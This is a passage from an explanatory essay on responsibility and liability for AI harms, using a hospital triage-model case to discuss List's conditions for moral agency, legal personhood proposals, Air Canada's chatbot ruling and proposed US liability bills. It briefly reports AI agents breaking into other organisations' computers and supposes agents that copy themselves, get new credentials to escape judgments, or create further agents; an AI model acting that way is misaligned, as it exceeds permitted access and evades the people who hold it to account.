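List defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of its representations. This definition doesn't require a brain, so robots and companies can meet it as well as animals. He suggests that companies are a special case of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic.

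The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that something is an agent of this kind if people can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. By this test, a company is an agent but a volcano isn't. List thinks passing the test is good evidence that something is an agent, but not what makes it one.

His argument is about systems that make high-stakes decisions with little human input. Simple systems such as a robotic floor cleaner or an automated train in a tunnel raise no new problem, and some weaker systems may be best understood as advanced tools. The triage model is a borderline case because its rankings can determine who lives but take effect only when a nurse confirms them.

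### Responsibility left over

People don't become responsible for everything a company or machine does just because they contributed to it. On List's view, they share responsibility for an AI system's actions only to the extent that they played one of these roles:

- **Enacting.** They operated the system knowingly, willingly and without coercion.
- **Authorising.** They allowed its use, for example as its owner, provider or regulator.
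- **Design.** They created or manufactured it, or made the policies behind it.

In the triage case, the nurse had an enacting role, the managers an authorising role and the engineers a design role. Each role comes with duties, including a duty to take care before anyone uses the system. But the system can do harm even if everyone fulfils these duties. List uses the weaker version of Himmelreich's definition, so such a case can still leave a responsibility gap.

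Companies have long produced gaps in responsibility. The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry, sank in the English Channel in 1987, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the legal proceedings that followed held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. Treating the company itself as responsible might have avoided this gap. List (2019) takes such cases as support for civil and even criminal liability for companies in *Group Responsibility*.

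The third step is easier to accept for the ferry company than for a machine whose makers and users all took proper care. It relies on an intuition about how much responsibility there ought to be. If everyone at the vendor and the hospital had done their job well, someone could reply that there was less responsibility to assign. List answers that an agent caused the harm, unlike in a natural disaster. That is a reason to look for a responsible agent, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one.

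### Parents and adult children

List responds to the objection that people must be responsible for what AI systems do because people build them. He compares designers to parents, who help to make their children who they are but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. A designer might likewise be a cause of what an AI system does without being responsible for it. Unlike Matthias, though, List doesn't think that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer.

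The analogy does show that causing an outcome does not automatically make someone responsible for it, but it is much less convincing as an account of how developers relate to their products. A parent cannot choose everything a child reads, test thousands of copies of the child before letting one leave home, or retrain the child as an adult. Developers can do the equivalent of all these things, and they usually profit from the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accepts that it has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child. So even if a model were responsible for its actions, its developer would usually retain a larger share of the responsibility than a parent does.

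### Fitness for responsibility

It would be very convenient if a machine could fill the gap that people leave. But List warns against concluding that it can from the fact that there is a gap. A hurricane may cause enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, and this doesn't make the hurricane responsible. The same goes for an animal or a simple robot, even though these can act in a minimal sense. Something has to have the right capacities before anyone can fairly hold it responsible, and he proposes three conditions:

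- **Moral agency.** It can judge its choices right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to assess its choices morally, or at least reasonable access to that information.
- **Control.** It has the control required to choose between its options.

List assumes that the conditions, perhaps with some refinement, are necessary and sufficient. A cat pursues goals but presumably makes no moral judgments, so it fails the first condition. Someone who grew up cut off from the relevant information may fail the second, and a compulsion can make a person fail the third.

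List thinks that moral agency depends on what a system can do and does not require consciousness. Subjective experience matters, in List's view, for whether something has rights for its own sake. A machine could therefore be to blame for harming someone even if nobody could harm the machine. Similarly, people already blame companies without supposing that a company feels anything.

Companies that meet the first condition do so through procedures. Many have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge a company's actions and get reasons in reply. Pettit calls agents that can give reasons in this way "conversable". List sees no reason why electronic hardware should prevent a machine from being such an agent, although he thought in 2021 that existing systems fell short. Philosophers disagree about whether machines can meet his conditions, but this step of the argument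 requires only that it be possible.

### Where the comparison with companies weakens

A company consists of people, so it can't change its mind or act unless something changes among its members. It was therefore necessary to show that a company's actions are more than the actions of its members, and the formal results about group decisions help with that. List has no such results for AI systems, but says he doesn't need them. An AI system's designers and operators influence it without being parts of it, so it is more separate from them than a company is from its staff.

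The same difference weakens the case for a machine's moral agency. A hospital can understand a complaint because some of the people who work there can, but an AI system has no members who could give it this ability. List replies that the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the whole system can respond to moral reasons. A machine would need a different one from a company, but not necessarily a worse one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks responsible machines are impossible. But we know where a company's ability comes from, while a developer would have to show that its machine has the ability at all.

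Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) go further and argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that the differences make corporate responsibility the wrong model for AI. Even if they are right, there would still be a case for holding a machine responsible if it met the three conditions. The comparison with corporations mainly shows that being human isn't one of the conditions, and the conditions can be assessed without that comparison.

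### The proposal for regulators

List wants regulators to allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems themselves, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility. A developer could engineer the system as a moral agent, or someone else could take full responsibility for what it does. Either way, regulators might also require assets or insurance to cover fines and compensation. He wants to stop people from avoiding responsibility for risky decisions by handing them to a machine.

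Developers can engineer a moral agent by programming moral rules into the system, which makes it easier to check in advance but requires them to write morality down precisely. Or they can train it on many examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgment better but makes its reliability harder to verify. List also mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", a recorder like those in aircraft that would let investigators reconstruct how the system reached a decision. Where developers can't make a system a moral agent, he suggests strict liability as a fallback, though he adds that society should first decide whether to let such systems make high-stakes decisions.

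*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. This objection would be serious if moral agency were the only route to a licence, but List would also license a system if someone accepted liability for it. That route would allow a triage model that is good at spotting heart attacks, and so could save many lives, but can't discuss right and wrong. The reply also argues that transferring liability works only by relying on principles of group responsibility that hold anyway, so AI needs no special rule. That may well be true, but it mostly challenges the proposal's novelty, and a regulator could still usefully insist on the transfer.

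A bigger difficulty is that a contract can transfer a debt but not guilt. An insurer that agrees to pay for every death the model causes doesn't become blameworthy for those deaths. A transfer of moral responsibility is more plausible when the person who accepts it understands the model and can change how the hospital uses it. Such a person would come close to satisfying Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. So for high-stakes systems that aren't moral agents, the best version of List's proposal would require much the same thing as meaningful human control.

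### Moral agents that are not responsible

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a less demanding kind of moral agency in 2004. They argued that an artificial agent can do good or evil without free will or mental states, and that it can be accountable for its actions without being responsible for them. On their account, people set a threshold for the agent's observable behaviour. The agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil insofar as its actions violate it.

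The hospital might set a threshold of ten minutes for how long anyone having a heart attack may wait. The triage model crossed it, which is a good reason to withdraw or retrain the model, and the hospital can conclude this without settling whether the model has a mind. But the verdict is of little use to the patient's daughter, who wants to know who should have acted differently. If the hospital calls the model evil in this sense, she learns little more than that it was unsafe. This kind of accountability is also weaker than answerability, because it doesn't require the model to give anyone its reasons.

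### Groups of people and machines

Responsibility might instead belong to a group that includes both people and machines, rather than to any one of its members. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, thinks people and AI agents might soon routinely work together in such groups, and asks who is responsible when the groups act badly. He starts with a scandal that didn't depend on AI, in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known and significant risk of infection.

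Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* explains why such groups might be a special problem. Sometimes responsibility for a joint outcome is just the sum of what individual people did rightly or wrongly. Dividing the blame may then be difficult in practice, but it raises no deeper puzzle. Floridi contrasts this with networks whose agents include humans, programs and hybrids. *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, by Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, likewise analyses networks of humans and AI as complex systems.

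List's account can handle mixed groups of people and software fairly naturally. If a company can be an agent, it presumably doesn't stop being one when software takes over some of its staff's work. The group could be responsible even though its software isn't, just as a hospital can be responsible although its filing system isn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want responsibility to stay with individuals, whereas a mixed group could bear responsibility of its own.

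An organization would still have to meet the three conditions as a group, and automation could make that harder. If software makes most of a hospital's decisions and nobody there can explain or revise them, the hospital becomes less conversable. Replacing staff with machines could then make the organization, the best candidate for filling the responsibility gap, less fit to be held responsible.

### What developers want from their models

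*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and is used in training them, describes something close to List's moral agent. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rules the company might have written, and to act well in cases the rules didn't foresee. The document includes a few absolute prohibitions but relies mainly on trained judgment. Anthropic accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate, much the same trade-off List described.

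In several passages, Anthropic treats Claude as something that can be responsible. It wants Claude to "take ownership of its behavior and mistakes", as an ethically mature adult would, and to avoid being morally responsible for actions whose risks clearly outweigh their benefits. This responsibility comes in degrees. If a user gets Claude's help by lying about the circumstances, at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm shifts to the user. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard when it acts without instructions, just as a financial adviser who makes bad investments unasked is more culpable than one who makes them on a client's instructions.

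Treating an AI system as morally responsible doesn't relieve the company that made it of responsibility. Anthropic describes itself as "ultimately responsible for Claude", and expects businesses that build products on Claude to take responsibility for its appropriate use in those products. For now, it also wants Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other ethical values. Claude may refuse to help with something it thinks is wrong, but it shouldn't lie or sabotage anything to avoid correction or shutdown. Accepting this oversight is compatible with being responsible, just as a nurse who has to leave the ward when the hospital suspends her is still responsible for what she does on her shifts.

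These passages are evidence of Anthropic's aims, but they don't show that Claude meets List's conditions. Anthropic warns that its training methods are imperfect, and a model might learn to talk about owning its mistakes without being able to judge what was wrong with them.

Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* criticises the comparison with human professionals on other grounds. It argues that Claude gets a professional's discretion but has no revocable licence and no liability, and that no institution bears the consequences of a bad decision. This is a little too strong, because Anthropic can withdraw a model and accepts ultimate responsibility for it. But professionals usually answer to someone other than the organisation that trained them. List's proposal would provide some of this missing accountability, because an outside regulator would grant the licence and could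 require insurance.

Microsoft, by contrast, wrote in a September 2026 draft code for its own models that AI should remain a tool under human control, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). The models must not resist correction or shutdown, and Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reported that they should fail a task if completing it would break a rule. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

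Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reported that Microsoft also says its models are not conscious and rejects pursuing legal personhood for them. These positions don't refute List, because his conditions for moral responsibility don't include consciousness or legal status. If Microsoft's models are just tools, his proposal would require someone else to accept responsibility before anyone used them autonomously in a hospital.

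The draft's overriding objective is for humans to keep "meaningful control" over AI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. An off switch is part of this, but it isn't enough for meaningful human control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. The hospital could have switched off the triage model at any time, but the patient died because nobody realised there was a reason to.

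### Blame in the triage case

On List's account, the triage model is not to blame for the patient's death because it has no moral agency. It can rank patients by urgency, but it can't judge that leaving someone waiting would be wrong, and nobody can change its ranking by giving it a moral reason. It may also have lacked the information it needed about unusual heart attacks.

The hospital is a much better candidate. Through its staff and committees, it can discuss what it owes its patients and change what it does. It controlled the purchase and the nurses' workload. The knowledge condition requires only reasonable access to the relevant information. The hospital had such access if the vendor would have answered a question about the model's typical errors. The vendor is a candidate too, because it knew about those errors and could have asked how long nurses would have for each check. The patient's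 daughter could blame one or both organisations without first finding an individual who satisfies the tracing condition.

If a regulator had followed List's proposal, the hospital or the vendor would have had to accept responsibility for the model before it was used with patients. The vendor might have objected that the rule covers only autonomous systems, and that this model isn't autonomous because a nurse confirms every ranking. But the nurse has so little time to check each ranking that the regulator should treat the model as autonomous in practice.

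The verdict could change with a more capable system. Suppose the hospital replaces the model with an AI agent that questions patients, explains its rankings, and revises them when a doctor gives it a good moral reason. One night it ranks a patient low to clear the queue faster, although it has the information to see that this is wrong and could easily have done otherwise. If the patient dies, the agent would be partly to blame by List's conditions. The managers who authorised its use and the engineers who designed it would still be responsible for their own part.

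## Proposals to make an AI system legally liable

Even if the hospital's AI agent were partly to blame for a patient's death, that would not by itself compensate the family. A court needs a person or entity it can order to pay, and that entity need not be a moral agent. A company gets legal personhood, the status of holding legal rights or duties in its own name, when its founders file the right papers, and no official checks whether it can tell right from wrong. Courts fine companies even though philosophers disagree about whether companies can be guilty of anything. A legislature could make an AI system liable in the same way, so the main question is whether this would do any good.

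### Electronic persons

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could be a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. No AI system at the time could have done the job. A trustee who mismanages the money has to compensate the beneficiaries, but a program has no money of its own. Solum answered that insurance could cover the loss.

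In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on liability for robots, asking the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. It also suggested that, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Despite its name, this status was mainly about paying for damage.

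More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter in 2018 against the European Parliament's suggestion of electronic personhood for robots. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal status would suit them. Treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights, they argued, while treating it like a company would require people behind it to represent and direct it. The European Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

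### Personhood in pieces

The letter's argument about legal status assumes that an AI system would have to take on the full legal status of a human or a company. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject this assumption in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They describe personhood as a bundle of duties and rights that societies can separate, much as someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An AI system could then be subject to sanctions without being able to vote, and could make contracts without anyone first deciding whether it was conscious.

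They give two precedents. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, because the local Māori regard it as an ancestor. The river's status mostly concerns what people owe it. In maritime law, by contrast, someone harmed by a ship can sue the ship itself. If its owners don't come to court, the court can have the ship sold to pay the claim. This is useful because the owners may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. An AI system that only had to pay for damage would need a status like the ship's.

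Leibo and colleagues worry most about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Because there would be nobody to sue, they would let a court seize the agent's money or shut down its software.

The comparison with ships gives only limited support to legal personhood for AI agents. American prosecutors bring forfeiture cases against cash and cars without treating them as people, and a law could similarly let courts seize an agent's money without giving the agent any legal status. Personhood would matter more if the agent had to sign contracts or own things in its own name.

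A simpler remedy would be to require a human or corporate sponsor for every AI system. Leibo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because sponsors can die or hide. Even a known owner might escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the system did. Missing sponsors are a real problem, but if the known owner's defence is too easy, legislators can remove it without creating a new kind of legal person.

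### What the liability would require

A court can't collect from an AI system unless it can identify the system. People can't easily change their bodies or relationships to escape a judgment, but a software agent may be able to copy itself and get new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to "phoenix companies", which people set up to leave an old company's liabilities behind.

A register of AI agents could take two forms. In the first, every agent has a permanent identity, tied to a human operator if there is one, and money that it forfeits if it breaks the rules. In the second, an agent's legal existence depends on its place in a network of supervisors, colleagues and organisations. If it causes harm, its supervisors may lose some of their freedom to operate too, and any copy of it inherits its bad reputation. In both designs, the companies that provide large base models would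 help with enforcement by refusing to serve agents without valid registration. This would work less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without asking the developer.

Identifying AI agents is useful whoever ends up liable for their actions. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have the government's standards institute develop ways to find, verify and monitor AI agents on an organisation's network. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* quotes one of the bill's sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, comparing this to licence plates and insurance for cars. A licence plate helps the police find the driver, who is the one fined.

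The second requirement is money. Leibo and colleagues cite Roman law, which let slave owners give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. The owner was liable for the slave's debts only up to the value of that fund. A modern version would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance. For disasters, speakers at a panel described in *Panel* (Keith, 2026) discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on insurance for nuclear accidents.

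Sanctions also have to achieve something. Leibo and colleagues hope they would deter other agents, satisfy people's wish for justice, take faulty systems out of use and help to correct them. Deterrence is the most doubtful of these. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whom they cite, argue that an AI with property can be deterred because it has something to lose. But this works only if the system wants money for some purpose and considers the risk of losing it. The triage model does neither. If a court fined it, whoever had to top up its account would bear the loss. Companies respond to fines because managers and shareholders suffer from them, and a fine on the triage model would likewise work only through people.

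Withdrawing or retraining a faulty model is more promising, but a hospital or regulator can do either without making the model legally liable.

### A shield for the people who profit

The main objection to electronic personhood is that people could use artificial persons to avoid liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). Suppose a vendor registers its triage model as a legal person and puts $500,000 in the model's account. If a patient's family then wins $2 million in court against the model, they can collect only $500,000, and the vendor keeps its licence fees.

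Defenders of the idea can correctly reply that companies carry the same risk, and that the law has reduced it. Legislators require some businesses to hold capital or insurance, and courts sometimes make owners pay if they have abused the company's separate legal status. But the vendor is probably already a company whose shareholders are protected from its debts, and defenders would still have to explain why it should have a second layer of protection.

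A better reply is that an AI system could be liable in addition to the people behind it. Taking the bundle apart allows this, because the system could have a duty to pay without its owner being protected. In the first kind of register that Leibo and colleagues describe, a court could pursue the operator as well as the agent. But the *peculium* is an awkward model for this, since it limited what the owner had to pay. If the operator can pay in full, it is hard to see what the family gains from suing the model too.

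The case for making an AI agent itself liable is strongest when its owner is dead or can't be found, because doing so may not protect anyone else from liability. It could still encourage abuse, because someone who expected an agent to cause damage would have a reason to hide their connection to it. Anyone who releases such an agent should therefore stay liable if investigators find them later, however much money the agent has. With that rule, an agent's own liability could be a sensible last resort.

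### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts and legislatures have mostly sought to hold a person or company liable rather than the AI system. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers could claim the discount after booking. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

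Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own answers. As Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) recounts, the tribunal rejected this and held the airline to what the chatbot had told its customer, Moffatt. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The chatbot had no money, so Moffatt could not have collected anything if the airline's argument had succeeded.

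The Canadian tribunal's small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but Dickinson Wright, a US law firm, expects American courts to reach the same result. The firm points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law on acting on behalf of others, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

According to Forkast, a California law signed in October 2025, AB 316, prevents developers and users of AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A victim presumably still has to prove the rest of the case.

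Other states have banned AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and parts of nature. These bans stop anyone from using a state-created electronic person to avoid liability, but they don't settle which human or company has to pay. They may also make it harder for a state to hold an ownerless agent itself liable, if it ever needs to do so as a last resort.

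### Five layers of choices

To work out who should pay, Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposes going through the human choices that shaped an AI system. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes his paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which sorts these choices into five layers. In the triage case they might look like this:

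1. **Objective.** The vendor decided what counted as a good ranking, and could have penalised missed heart attacks much more heavily than false alarms.
2. **Training and alignment.** The vendor chose the patient records, and perhaps included too few unusual heart attacks.
3. **Deployment.** The hospital decided where to use the model and how many rankings each nurse had to confirm.
4. **Use.** The nurse confirmed the low ranking.
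5. **Ongoing care.** Both organisations could have looked for missed heart attacks after the model went into service.

Being on this list doesn't make anyone liable. At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. A developer can be responsible for a known kind of failure even if it could not have predicted the particular output. This is close to Himmelreich's view that control over a risk can be enough for responsibility. It seems right for the vendor, which knew its model had limits.

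Hilbert accepts that his framework would be hard to enforce. Several companies may have contributed to the same injury in ways that nobody can separate. He compares this with Superfund, the US law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one polluter can sometimes be made to pay for the whole cleanup. An injured person also can't see inside the system to gather evidence, so Hilbert suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, the company might have to show that it took adequate care. Later changes to a system also complicate enforcement, and lawsuits take years while the system stays in use.

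The Brighter Side of News quotes Hilbert's claim that every AI "without exception" starts with goals that a human defines. Even if this is true, a court can't hold that person liable if it can't identify them.

### Dogs and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have a proposal that covers both situations. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that they start from medieval English animal law, which treated dogs differently from foxes and wolves. They classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

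| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people have modified |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create further agents |

In an analogy between AI systems and animals, owners pay for the harm their dogs do, and pit bulls need closer regulation. People largely tolerate foxes, although someone who deliberately releases a malicious model could still be liable. The researchers want rules that keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags" that identify a system's owner and its permissions.

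If nobody can trace an autonomous agent to a human, Weinstock would make the agent itself liable, as corporations are. Insurance pools funded by the industry, or government funds, could help compensate victims. The corporate model is a slightly odd choice because, as Harvard Magazine notes, it also shields owners and shareholders from some liability. That protection is useless for an agent without an owner, and it might appeal to an owner who wants to stay hidden. The insurance pool is a better idea because it can pay victims without anyone having to decide the agent's legal status.

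### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Some laws require a guilty state of mind, so finding the responsible company isn't always enough to hold it liable. This became a practical problem in 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

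The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents would make them read like a criminal indictment (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap uses almost exactly this comparison with a human. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks companies can no longer plausibly claim ignorance after several such incidents. But a former senior Justice Department official would not use the present law for these cases.

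On October 1, 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make such cases easier to bring. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* has a misleading headline, because the bill would hold people and companies liable. It has a different standard for each group:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
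- **Developers** would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the bill had been introduced. Congress had not passed it by November 9, when Dickinson Wright noted that no federal statute yet covered liability for AI agents.

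The standard for developers resembles the first part of the tracing condition, which concerns understanding the system. The bill would also help with the second part, since executives who could go to prison would have little doubt that others might hold them to account. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

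### Liability without control or understanding

Strict liability can apply even when the tracing condition is not met. A company might have to pay for a failure that nobody there understood or could have prevented. This can still be fair, because the company profits from the system and can insure against its failures more easily than a patient can. But compensation paid to a patient's family is not evidence that anyone ever understood the system and expected to answer for it.

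Contracts can also separate liability from control. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the triage vendor used similar terms, the hospital might have to pay for errors in a model that it didn't train and can't inspect. The vendor would then have the least reason to worry about those errors, even though it knows the model best. List's proposal that someone accept liability before a system goes into use has the same weakness if the regulator doesn't restrict who that can be.

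Hawley argues that liability would change how companies behave. In remarks reported by MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he predicted that AI companies would give more attention to developing and training their agents if they had to answer for the damage. That is plausible for a developer, which can change the agent, but much less so for a customer who can't. So liability is most likely to bring about what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want if it falls on those who can find out about a danger and do something about it.

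### Who pays in the triage case

Making the triage model a legal person would not help the family. The model has known owners, and Leibo and colleagues propose sanctioning AI systems directly mainly for cases where no owner can be found. The Berkman Klein scheme would class the model as a "pit bull", and according to Harvard Magazine, hospitals and manufacturers can be liable for such systems.

The family's best claim against the hospital is negligence. A hospital that leaves its nurses so little time to catch a model's mistakes has arguably not taken reasonable care. If the nurse was also careless, the hospital, as her employer, would normally have to pay for that too. Against the vendor, the family could argue that the model was a defective product or came without a proper warning. The AI LEAD Act, another proposed US law, would create a federal claim for such cases, according to the Senate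 Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The AI Agent Accountability Act wouldn't help the family, because it applies to hacking, not to ranking a patient too low.

The hospital and the vendor should therefore share the cost. The vendor should pay a large share if it knew that the model missed unusual heart attacks and didn't tell the hospital. If the vendor did warn the hospital, and the hospital kept the same shifts, the hospital should pay more. Under Hilbert's rule on evidence, the vendor would have to produce its test results, so the family wouldn't have to guess at them.

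If both had taken every reasonable precaution, the family could still receive money through strict liability or a compensation fund. None of this requires anyone to explain to the daughter why her father had to wait. The two companies' insurers could settle the claim in full before a court heard any evidence, and she would still have no explanation.

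## The view that no responsibility gap needs closing

Meaningful human control, responsible machines and electronic persons all respond to the worry that an AI system might kill someone and leave nobody to blame. Some philosophers don't share this worry. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides the field into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept that they exist but think people need not be so concerned, and those who are concerned.

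### What would be bad about a gap

In a 2022 article, Peter Königs accepted that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denied that these must be a problem. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why a gap would be bad. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) considers two possible reasons. People may want to blame and punish someone after a harm, and blaming can help them defend the values they share. But perhaps people should sometimes overcome the desire to blame, and the value of blaming may vary between uses of AI.

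One argument for this view is that a gap in blame is bad only if blame would have done some good that nothing else could do as well. In some uses of AI, blame would do no such good, so a gap there isn't bad. For instance, a regulator can withdraw a faulty model and a compensation fund can pay a victim's family without either finding a culprit.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that Königs's position makes no sense, because a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved would be like a calamity that bothers nobody. This may be right about the word "gap", but it doesn't settle much, since Himmelreich's example of animals suggests that some gaps bother hardly anyone.

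A more serious problem is carelessness, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect from people with a ready excuse. Someone on Königs's side could answer that strict liability gives a vendor a financial reason to be careful. That is a decent answer for companies, but it doesn't help a family that wants an explanation. If this answer succeeds, a hospital doesn't have to satisfy the tracing condition just to have someone to blame. The hospital would still be wise to employ someone who understands the model, because that person could prevent deaths.

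### Danaher on tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps. In a tragic choice, two obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and whoever decides must fail in one. One of his examples is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50.

Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. They say that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, or that the doctor should save whoever would gain more years of healthy life. Danaher answers with Bernard Williams's distinction between conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. If a man thinks he got married on a Friday and then learns that the date was a Saturday, he drops his first belief completely. But if he chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York, he may go on wishing he had seen New York. Williams thinks moral conflicts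 are like conflicts of desire, so the doctor's sense that she failed the other patient remains after she has decided.

Danaher's argument is roughly this:

1. Many moral choices are tragic, or at least seem so to the people who face them.
2. People can deny the tragedy, make the choice and live with the guilt, or hand the choice to someone else, and each of these has costs.
3. A machine feels no distress, so handing it the choice costs less than handing it to a person.
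4. People get this benefit only if they don't then hold someone responsible for what the machine chose.
5. So some responsibility gaps are worth having.

Ezio Di Nucci's work suggests an objection to the fourth step. If hospital managers let a machine divide up their budget, they seem just as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if making the choice oneself would not have been. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field don't choose where the boundary goes. He adds that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

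His last point is persuasive, but it makes it less clear that there is a gap. If nobody should blame a doctor for choosing between two patients with equal claims, then handing the choice to a machine removes no blame, and the case doesn't meet Himmelreich's definition. Danaher could reply that he mainly welcomes a forward-looking gap, in which people no longer have to regard the choice as theirs to make. That is a relief, but it also gives hospitals an incentive to present ordinary understaffing as tragedy. Danaher wants institutions to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it, and he suggests social insurance funds for unexpected harm.

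Danaher's view conflicts with meaningful human control on how much people should know about a system. The tracking condition requires a system to be demonstrably responsive to the relevant reasons, whereas Danaher thinks designers may sometimes leave a system opaque so that nobody has to spell out its trade-offs. Yet he would delegate only if people can be confident that the system is reliable and engages with those trade-offs. That confidence is hard to combine with opacity. If a hospital tests a model on enough pairs of patients to be confident in how it chooses, the staff will learn which patients it tends to favour and will have to decide whether they can accept that.

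### Tigard on flexible practices

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if people can trace responsibility for a machine's action to some human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then the demand for someone to blame was a mistake, and again there is no gap.

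The second half of this looks too quick, since a victim's family could reasonably feel that it dismisses their complaint by definition. But Tigard also thinks responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. People already hold owners to account for dogs that bite unpredictably. They also demand reasons from one another, even though hidden biases often prevent people from giving their true reasons. Tigard thinks people can similarly demand that an AI system do better in future, while accepting that it can't answer for itself as a moral agent.

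Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, agree with much of this, but object that Tigard doesn't explain what justifies these practices. People might be wrong to go on demanding answers, so the fact that they do isn't enough to justify it. Vallor and Vierkant borrow a justification from Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think holding people responsible is worthwhile because it gradually makes them more responsible.

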